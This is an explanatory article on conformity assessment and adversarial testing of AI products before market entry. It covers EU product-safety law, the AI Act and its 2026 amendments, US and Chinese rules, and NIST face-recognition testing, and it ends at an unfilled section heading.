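# Product testing and adversarial testing of AI systems before market entry

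## What is conformity assessment, and where does testing fit in it?

Conformity assessment shows whether a product, process, service or organisation meets specified requirements. Many products cannot lawfully be sold without it. In the European Union these include toys, lifts, pacemakers and cycle helmets, and a 2024 law, the AI Act, extends the method to some products that contain artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI, and outside groups that examine it, also rely on adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, as an attacker or a careless user might. This practice has its roots in military exercises and computer security.

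The international standards organisations ISO and IEC maintain the vocabulary of conformity assessment, most of which is older than the AI industry. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though the result can also be negative. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, for example in a regulation or a technical standard, and it can be detailed or quite general. A product can therefore pass every part of its assessment and still have a hazard that the requirements don't cover.

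In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, conformity assessment consists of selecting what to examine, determining the facts about it, reviewing those facts, attesting to the result and, in some schemes, continuing to monitor afterwards. Testing is one way of determining the facts, along with inspection and audit, and the three produce rather different evidence.

In conformity assessment, testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure. The evidence is usually a measurement. Much of its value comes from the procedure, which can hold other variables steady so that a second laboratory can repeat the test and get nearly the same number. Product testing adds a pass mark, which the definition does not include. A laboratory measures the finished product by a fixed procedure and compares the result with a stated limit.

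A qualified inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms, either to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. Inspection can cover things no instrument measures, such as whether the guard on a machine is adequate, but another inspector might disagree. An auditor gathers information and evaluates how far the object meets requirements fixed in advance. The object is often a company's quality management system, which is its documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. Most of the evidence then comes from records and interviews, which provide direct evidence about the company but only indirect evidence about the product.

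In certification, a third party reviews the results of tests, inspections or audits and formally states that the object meets the requirements. This generates no new evidence, so a certificate is only as informative as the activity behind it, and buyers often don't know which activity that was. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled most of its breast implants with industrial-grade silicone, a fraud that came to light in 2010. The testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified its production process, and told critics that checking the silicone had not been part of its job.

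### Who does the assessing

A first-party assessment is one that the provider of the product carries out. ISO/IEC also include work by any outside body that acts for the provider and under the provider's control. An AI developer that hires a red-teaming contractor and directs the contractor's work is therefore still doing first-party assessment.

In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as when a buyer checks a supplier's goods before paying. The ISO/IEC examples of bodies that represent users include consumer groups and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law. On that reading, a government agency that tests an AI model on the public's behalf is arguably a second party, although most people would call it independent.

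A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object of assessment as a user. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, or freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can be independent without being impartial. For example, a laboratory that no other organisation owns may still want repeat business from the customer. The term "independent evaluator", common in discussions of AI, combines the two ideas and means a tester who neither built the system nor gains from a particular result.

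### The European chain of trust

EU law for many kinds of goods follows a common template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. The Product Compliance Institute, in *EU: Product legislation* (2025), counts 30 legal acts that align with it. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) sets out the template, which divides the work between legislators, engineers and manufacturers.

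Legislators write only "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve and, where possible, leave out technical detail. The wording must be precise enough to be legally binding and to let someone assess a product without a technical standard. A European standardisation body then supplies the detail in a harmonised standard, which it adopts at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Member states and the Commission can object to a standard that does not fully satisfy the law.

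Manufacturers need not use the harmonised standard. They may rely on other specifications, including their own, but the European Union's *Conformity assessment*, a guidance page for businesses, warns that they must then explain in more detail how the product complies. In practice, this makes using the harmonised standard easier and puts manufacturers at a real disadvantage when there isn't one. A standard takes six years on average, and the Commission estimates that changes it proposed in October 2026 would cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal, which still needs the approval of Parliament and Council, would also let manufacturers use interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. A six-year wait matters far more for AI than for helmets because AI changes so much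 faster. Six years before the proposal, ChatGPT was still two years from release.

The manufacturer must next show that the product conforms. The 2008 Decision sets out procedures for this, called modules, which range from least to most stringent, and legislators choose among them according to the risk. Under the least stringent, the manufacturer assesses its own product. More stringent modules require the participation of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task and notified to the Commission. Even then, the manufacturer still has the duty to carry out the assessment, on the reasoning that it knows the design and production process best.

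Notified bodies must themselves be assessed, preferably through accreditation, in which a national authority formally confirms that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. A member state may instead evaluate the body itself, but must then give the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence. The other member states have a set period to object before the body starts work, because its certificates will be accepted across the Union. These safeguards were introduced partly because earlier criteria had not produced a uniformly high level of performance among notified bodies, as the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the Decision.

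At the end of the process, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets all the applicable requirements and that the manufacturer takes full responsibility for this, though shoppers may mistake it for official approval. A notified body's certificate supports the statement for some products, but for others the only support is the manufacturer's own file.

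### One cycle helmet

Type examination is the module that matters most for what follows. A notified body examines one design, and its approval covers every unit made to that design. According to nlfnorm.cz's *Module B*, the body can examine a specimen of the complete product that is representative of the intended production, or it can test specimens of the essential parts and review the technical documents.

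EU law, for example, classes cycle helmets as personal protective equipment, and the essential requirement is, roughly, that such equipment absorb enough of a blow to prevent injury. A laboratory can't measure "enough" without further instructions, so the European standard for cycle helmets, EN 1078, specifies a test. A technician fits the helmet to a dummy head containing a sensor, drops it so that it hits a steel anvil at a set speed, and reads the peak deceleration, which may not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

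*The EU type-examination process, through the manufacturer's eyes*, by the Hungarian firm Bimeo, describes the steps for protective equipment in general. The manufacturer identifies the product's risk category and the harmonised standard that applies, and compiles the technical documentation. It then applies to one notified body and sends in a specimen, which must match what the factory will produce and not be a prototype that differs from it. The notified body studies the documents, runs the standard's tests or has another laboratory run them, and assesses any test reports the manufacturer already has. If the product meets the requirements, the notified body issues a type-examination certificate. The manufacturer then checks that production matches the approved type, signs the declaration, applies the CE marking and starts shipping. For equipment in the highest risk category, which does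 not include cycle helmets, a notified body continues to check production.

An impact test ruins the helmet, so the helmets sold in shops have not been tested this way. Buyers rely on an inference from a few tested specimens to the whole production run.

### Meeting a specification and looking for failure

The drop test checks whether the helmet meets the specification. An adversarial tester with the same helmet would ignore the prescribed procedure and try to make it fail. They might look for the spot where a vent thins the foam, spray the shell with a paint whose solvent softens the liner, or fasten the strap as loosely as children do, and then hit the helmet.

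With an AI product the contrast is sharper. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A product test might put a thousand fixed questions to it and require 95 per cent correct answers. An adversarial tester might claim to be a nurse, wrap a request for a lethal dose in a short story, or paste in a forged leaflet, and keep changing tack until a safeguard gives way. (A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its outputs.)

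Product tests and adversarial tests also produce different kinds of results. A product test gives a figure that a buyer can compare with a rival product's, but it covers only properties that someone thought to specify. In an adversarial test, one success proves that the system can fail and shows how. A week without a success is much weaker evidence, because the system may be robust or the tester may have lacked time, access or ideas.

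Adversarial testing does not fit easily into the ISO/IEC scheme, which defines testing as following a procedure. A good attacker departs from procedure whenever something looks promising, so the work is closer to an inspection based on professional judgement. But once attackers have found a failure, a standards committee can add a check for it to the next specification, and any competent laboratory can then run that check.

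### Model and system

Before either kind of test, someone has to decide what is being assessed. An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings a developer has adjusted using data until it turns inputs, such as an X-ray image or a typed question, into useful outputs. An AI system is the working product built around one or more models. It adds the user interface, standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a database, a web browser or a car.

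The difference is like that between foam and a helmet, except that the same "foam" is used in very different goods. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks, so the same model may be used in a homework helper, a legal search tool and the medicines chatbot. A test result for the model does not carry over to each system, because a system's filters may block a failure that the bare model shows, and its tools may enable a harm that the bare model could not cause. A result for one system does not carry over to another either. ISO/IEC define validation, which is closely related to testing, by reference to a specific intended use, which the medicines chatbot has but the underlying model does not.

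### What type examination takes for granted

Approving a whole product line from one specimen makes sense only if every unit behaves like the specimen. Factories work hard to make units uniform, and the rules reinforce this. For example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *PART 8* pairs type examination with a second module, in which the manufacturer controls its own production to ensure that it conforms to the approved type.

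Type examination works when the tested specimen represents the units sold. Every copy of an AI model is the same file, but its behaviour varies with how it is used. A helmet has to cope with one kind of event, and a modest number of drops covers the range fairly well. A language model accepts anything a user can type, and different customers run it with different instructions and documents. Many products also choose each word partly at random, so a single copy may answer a question well and then badly a minute later. Whether the answers in the laboratory resemble those users will get depends on how well the testers sampled the situations of use, and type examination has no equivalent step.

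Type examination also assumes that the product stays the same after the test. In the EU, a "substantially modified" product may need a fresh assessment, the law firm Cooley (2022) explains. According to another firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, the criteria in the Commission's official guide to product rules include whether the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that was not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Under the 2008 Decision, anyone who modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, which could matter a great deal to a company that adapts another company's model.

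The rule suits products that rarely change, such as an industrial lathe that its owner rebuilds once in ten years. The provider of an AI product may change it every week by retraining the model, swapping in a newer one, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to another tool, and customers may not notice. Some of these changes will increase the risk, and often the only way to find out which ones is to test again.

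## Which laws require an AI product to be tested before release, and by whom?

The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for testing AI before sale, though most of them do not apply yet. It prohibits a few practices, imposes few or no duties on most AI systems, and requires providers to test the systems it classifies as high-risk and put them through a conformity assessment before release. General-purpose AI models have separate rules, which already apply.

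The European Union amended the Act before the high-risk rules took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for some systems and a year for others, and changed some of the rules on who assesses what.

### Which systems are high-risk

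Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. They fall under biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list. A provider can still conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning before release and register the system. National authorities may ask to see the reasoning, but nobody has to approve it in advance.

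EU safety law already covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and requires a third party to assess some of them. AI is also high-risk if it is one of the products that must be assessed this way, or a safety component of one. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

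How a product is classified therefore depends largely on what its provider intends it for. If the medicines chatbot is offered to doctors for deciding on a patient's treatment, it is probably a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, and so a high-risk system. The same software offered as a general reference work is probably neither.

### What providers must test

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to maintain a risk management system, which includes testing, for as long as the AI system exists. Providers may test at any point in development but must do so before release. The tests must show that the AI system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

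The Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. This is a product test, with probabilistic thresholds to allow for AI systems getting some cases wrong. But the Act contains no figures. Helmet makers must all meet the same limit, whereas a company selling exam-marking software must decide for itself, until a standard does so, what to measure, such as agreement with human markers, and whether a score of 90 per cent is enough. It must make both decisions before it sees the results.

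Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate the risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", though it does not mention adversarial testing. The term covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). For a chatbot, a provider probably can't evaluate these risks well without having someone try to misuse it. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, for example with inputs designed to make the model err.

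These duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A bank that builds credit-scoring software purely for its own use is also a provider. The Act mostly does not regulate research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a recruitment tool on actual applicants. Providers of stand-alone systems could already run such tests under certain safeguards, and the 2026 amendments extend this permission to AI in many regulated products. Member states may now also allow real-world tests for cars, aircraft and some other products if they first adopt a framework that requires an agreed testing plan.

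Many providers will build on another company's AI without being able to examine its internals. Under the amended Article 25, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the duty to test. The original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing and validation. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and many companies will probably include this in their standard terms. A company that supplies a model as a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get.

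### Most stand-alone systems: the provider assesses itself

For stand-alone systems in every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider judges whether the test results and the rest of the evidence show conformity. The European Commission's *Article 43* sends these systems through "internal control", a procedure that involves no notified body.

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three checks for the provider to carry out. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. No outsider has to see a test result before the product goes on sale. The Act applies this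 procedure to software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps to decide asylum claims.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by four specialists at Germany's national accreditation body, points out that internal control also lacks the follow-up audits that a notified body carries out, and the provider assesses its quality management system once. The Commission can later require a notified body to assess these AI systems, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Their capacity may well decide whether it does so for some years.

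A provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. It must use a notified body if it has applied them only in part, or if neither exists. Missing standards therefore lead to more outside assessment of biometric systems, but not of recruitment software. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body.

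### What a notified body does

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. Testing is part of the documentation examination, in point 4.

The body first examines the provider's file, which includes the results of the provider's own tests. The body can also have full access to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, where they are relevant and as far as its task requires. If the file leaves questions unanswered, the body may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

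The body assessing conformity can examine the trained model and its parameters, or numerical settings, only if this is necessary for the assessment and it has exhausted all other reasonable means. It must give reasons for the request, and laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. Without this access, the body can still run the finished system and record what it does, but it might never look for a cause of failure that ordinary use does not reveal.

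If the body finds that the system conforms, it issues a certificate. Otherwise it must refuse and explain why, and if the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may run additional tests during these audits. The provider must also tell the body about changes that could affect compliance.

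A notified body has much more discretion than a helmet laboratory. Annex VII does not specify how many tests the provider should have run, or what should make the body dissatisfied with them. One body might accept a well-organised file after a few questions, while another might insist on running its own tests, and both would be following the procedure. Harmonised standards could make bodies more consistent. Until then, a certificate will often mean that experts have read the provider's test results and found them convincing, which is closer to an audit than to a helmet drop test.

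### AI inside regulated products

For AI in a lift, toy or medical device, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure already required by the law for that product. The AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure, so companies don't need two parallel assessments. However, legislators chose most of these procedures before anyone expected the products to contain AI.

Jacobs and colleagues matched each type of product to the procedures open to it and found that every module in the 2008 template is available for at least one type. Some combinations, such as type examination followed by the manufacturer's own production control, examine the product but do not audit the company's quality management system. Another procedure, called full quality assurance, relies mainly on auditing the company. They argue that neither approach is enough for AI, because auditing only the company leaves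 the system unexamined, and a single examination is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to predict. In those cases, it also matters how the company deals with unforeseen changes.

The 2024 text of the Act allowed an assessment of the product alone, because it added technical checks from Annex VII to the product procedures but no assessment of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added that assessment but deleted the sentence that imposed the technical checks, so under full quality assurance a notified body might never have had to examine the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that both kinds of assessment must be mandatory.

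The article came out on 17 July 2026, and the adopted law appeared a week later without the flaw. The new Article 43(3) requires assessors to examine the quality management system. It also applies the follow-up audits and the technical checks in points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII, under which assessors can demand more tests and must run tests themselves if the provider's are inadequate. This rule is stricter than the one in either the 2024 text or the proposal.

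Other parts of the critique still hold. The AI Act does not treat a product as high-risk if the law governing that product requires no third-party assessment, however much danger the AI adds. For example, most custom-made medical devices are exempt from third-party assessment even when they belong to a high-risk class, so the Act's high-risk requirements, including the duty to test under Article 9, do not apply to AI in them. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction, and the 2026 amendments did not correct it.

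Manufacturers of some products, including certain toys and boats, can also avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The amended Act lets them keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, as long as they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such AI. Presumably nobody then carries out the checks in Annex VII, and the manufacturer judges its own tests. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that particular duties under the AI Act can be limited, including testing under Article 9 and the quality management system. The overall level of protection must not fall, but how far these duties are limited will depend largely on how the Commission judges equivalence.

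The amendments moved machinery out of this group and put it with cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements for AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Systems built on a company's own general-purpose model

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The amended Article 75 also makes it solely responsible for enforcing the Act against many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The same applies to AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines.

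Under Article 75(1e), if such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for assessing and testing it before release. The Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work, whereas in the ordinary procedure the provider may choose any notified body. The provider pays the notified body directly.

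This step towards official testing will probably affect few of the big AI companies' products. Apart from the platforms and search engines, it excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones can need a third-party assessment. For example, an emotion-recognition service that a company builds on its own model is still covered, but an ordinary chatbot from the same company is not.

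### Dates, standards and notified bodies

None of the duties for high-risk systems had taken effect by December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk are included here for comparison. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

| AI system or model | Who assesses it before release | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
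| Biometric system, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product | A notified body, or in some cases the manufacturer if it applies standards | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider, with no certificate | 2 August 2025 |

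The European Union attributed the delay to harmonised standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that were behind schedule in July 2026. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, although the Commission is supposed to have supporting measures in place in time. If standards are still missing in December 2027, providers of recruitment software will assess themselves against the text of the law alone, and all providers of biometric systems will need a notified body at the same time.

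A notified body needs a designation under the AI Act, and a new list of codes defines what each designation covers. One set of codes covers product types, and another covers the three kinds of biometric system (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition). A third covers technologies, with separate entries for image and video processing, generative AI and "emerging" types such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A body competent to assess software for reading X-rays will not automatically be allowed to assess a medical chatbot.

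To avoid a bottleneck, the amendments let notified bodies that already work under product laws assess high-risk AI in those products, if their designation under those laws included a check of certain independence and competence requirements. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can seek both designations in a single application where the product law provides for it. No older product law covers biometric systems, so their assessment depends on new designations.

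A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may also keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The exemption gives companies a reason to release before the deadline, but AI products change so often that many won't keep it for long.

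### A prohibition that makes testing necessary

Since 2 December 2026, one of the 2026 amendments has prohibited AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

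The law does not explicitly require testing, but a company that offers an image generator can hardly know whether the output is reproducible, or whether its filter is adequate, unless someone has tried to get past the filter. Under the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the European Union's law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable attempts at circumvention into account. This in effect requires adversarial testing, and it applies to far more products than the high-risk rules do. Such testing raises a legal problem because possessing child abuse material is a crime. The recitals give red teaming to check compliance as an example of legitimate use where national law provides a defence.

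### General-purpose models

The Act's rules on high-risk systems and notified bodies do not cover general-purpose models, because the Act does not classify these models as AI systems. It has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to belong to it if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which Article 9 does not explicitly mention, to identify and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

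No notified body checks the results, and a provider can release a model without a certificate. Article 55 does not specify when the tests must take place. Under Recital 114 of the Act, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market, and the testing may be internal or independent and external, as appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so Article 55 alone probably doesn't oblige a company to let outsiders test its model.

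Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) at the Commission's invitation. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical experience and adequate information security.

The commitment has two exemptions. First, a company need not bring in outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks have already been found acceptable. The company has to show this by comparing, for example, the models' benchmark scores and design. Second, a company is exempt if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk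 is acceptable. In both cases the provider makes the first judgement, so a company that did not want outside testers would have some room to argue that it is exempt. It would still have to defend its reasoning to the AI Office, to which signatories submit a report on each model around the time of release.

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined in 2025. Once the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, companies may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show this by other means. The Code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity.

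The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office may do this when the provider has supplied insufficient information or when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, has issued a formal alert about systemic risk. Providers that refuse access face fines.

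The AI Office's evaluations can involve deeper access than those under Annex VII. The EU's implementing rules confirm that the Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft also listed the model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Unlike a notified body, an evaluator working for the AI Office does not have to exhaust every other method first. But the Office has had this investigative power only since August 2026, and a company does not have to wait for an evaluation before it releases a model.

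### The United States and China

US federal law has no general requirement to test an AI model before release, although the rules for particular products, such as medical devices, still apply when those products contain AI. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

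Events soon cast doubt on whether the US framework was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice. If that is right, companies need a licence whose requirements have not been published. A company assessed by a notified body can read the requirements beforehand, but the US administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework, The Information reported.

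State laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators took part, though they can lawfully report that none did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

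Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the audits are annual and not tied to releases, a company could launch several models between audits.

China makes release depend on a test. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, which in practice it does before launch. The company tests the service itself or hires an outside body, largely to see whether the service produces prohibited content. It then submits the results for review to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that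 only builds an application on a model that has already been through this process completes a simpler registration. In the EU, by contrast, each provider of a high-risk system has to show conformity for its own system, even if other providers use the same model.

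## How does an independent laboratory test an AI product?

The AI Act attaches no figures to its legal duties, so someone has to turn each duty into a number, and a laboratory then has to measure that number well enough for outsiders to rely on the result. Face verification is a useful example because few uses of AI have such a long record of independent testing, although the Act does not classify it as high-risk. A bank's app might compare a selfie with a customer's passport photo to decide whether both show the same person. Much of the testing record comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world free of charge.

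### Fixing the product and its use

The laboratory first records exactly what it is testing, because a product's name alone doesn't identify its settings or components. In a banking app, for example, face verification software turns two photos into lists of numbers and compares the lists to produce a similarity score. The app accepts the customer if the score reaches a set threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation on NIST's tests, explains that the system's owner chooses the threshold to suit its own policy. A lower threshold turns away fewer genuine customers but lets in more impostors. A tester therefore treats the same software as two different products if two banks run it at different thresholds. The record should cover the threshold, the camera, any check on photo quality and any component that detects attacks, such as someone holding a printed photo up to the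 camera.

The version matters just as much. One version of the Onfido software ranked 289th in a category of NIST's one-to-one test and its successor ranked 178th, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026). Grother gives a more direct example, since a ranking also depends on what rivals submit. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily.

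Next, the laboratory writes down the conditions in which the product is supposed to work. Grother calls these the "capture envelope", and they can be narrow, with the head turned or nodded by no more than 5 degrees. When a face turns further from the camera, the software misses more true matches and accepts more false ones. A face only 32 pixels wide can also score highly against a stranger's. Old photos cause errors too. NIST used a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI to search a gallery of 1.6 million photos for people who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. The algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men.

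A laboratory can't judge whether an algorithm is accurate enough without knowing its intended use. Suppose an algorithm confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. An impostor who tries one stolen passport in a bank's app has a one in a million chance of being accepted. Grother applies the same algorithm to a casino that compares every visitor with a list of 500 known cheats. Each visitor then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being mistaken for someone on the list, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino can expect five false alarms.

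### From a legal duty to a number

High-risk systems must be accurate, and testers of face recognition have agreed to measure accuracy with two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A laboratory has to report both at the same threshold, since software that rejected every comparison would have a false match rate of zero.

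The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without a password, certifies biometric products and limits how often they may accept the wrong person or reject the right one. An Alliance-approved laboratory tests the working product on live volunteers. The limit for accepting the wrong person is 1 in 10,000. Resistance to attacks is tested separately.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) has the assessor describe the application and its context, analyse the risks and set objectives before choosing any criteria, because the criteria depend on the context. Software that reads job applications needs different criteria from software that looks for defects in car bodies.

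*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties under 11 requirements, splits these into 48 smaller ones and matches them with 66 checks. Each check is either a test, which observes how the system behaves, or a control, which covers procedures, documents and organisational safeguards. Only 13 are tests, including stress testing, fairness measures for protected groups, and a check on whether the system's stated confidence matches its actual performance.

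None of the 13 tests has a pass mark. For fairness, the assessor checks that someone has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but the list doesn't specify which metric to use or how large a gap is tolerable. Some of the tests only confirm that other testing took place. For red teaming, for example, the assessor checks whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as binding or complete, and it may be most useful for showing which duties still lack a measure.

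They tried out the list on software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. They are analysing this software with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some entries describe finished work, such as a test with simulated attacks, and others give instructions for work still to be done. The performance entry calls for several measurements, including the detection rate and the delay under heavy traffic. It gives no required values, so a laboratory using the list would have no grounds for failing the product.

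### Test data the developer has not seen

AI software can do well on the examples it was trained on but fail on new ones, so a laboratory needs its own secret test data. NIST withholds its test photos from developers and tests each algorithm as a black box, without examining how it works, which also protects the developer's trade secrets. But a developer who submits version after version learns a little from each score, so even a secret test set becomes less reliable over time.

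The laboratory must also know the right answers. Official records sometimes list one person under two identities, and if the software correctly matches the two records, the laboratory counts a false match. Grother names such mistakes, along with twins and siblings, as causes of high similarity scores between supposedly different people. When the limit on false matches is 1 in 10,000, a couple of wrong labels could fail a good product. The right answers are harder to establish for software that ranks job applicants, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

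Pairing people at random makes the software look more accurate, since a young man and an elderly woman are easy to tell apart. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that the agency pairs only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth for its figures on demographic groups. NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, so NIST measures them by comparing airport entry photos with good reference portraits.

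Testing an algorithm on NIST's archived images allows millions of comparisons but evaluates only the algorithm. A certification test with volunteers has a far smaller sample, but it also covers the effects of the camera, the lighting and movement of the customer's hand.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

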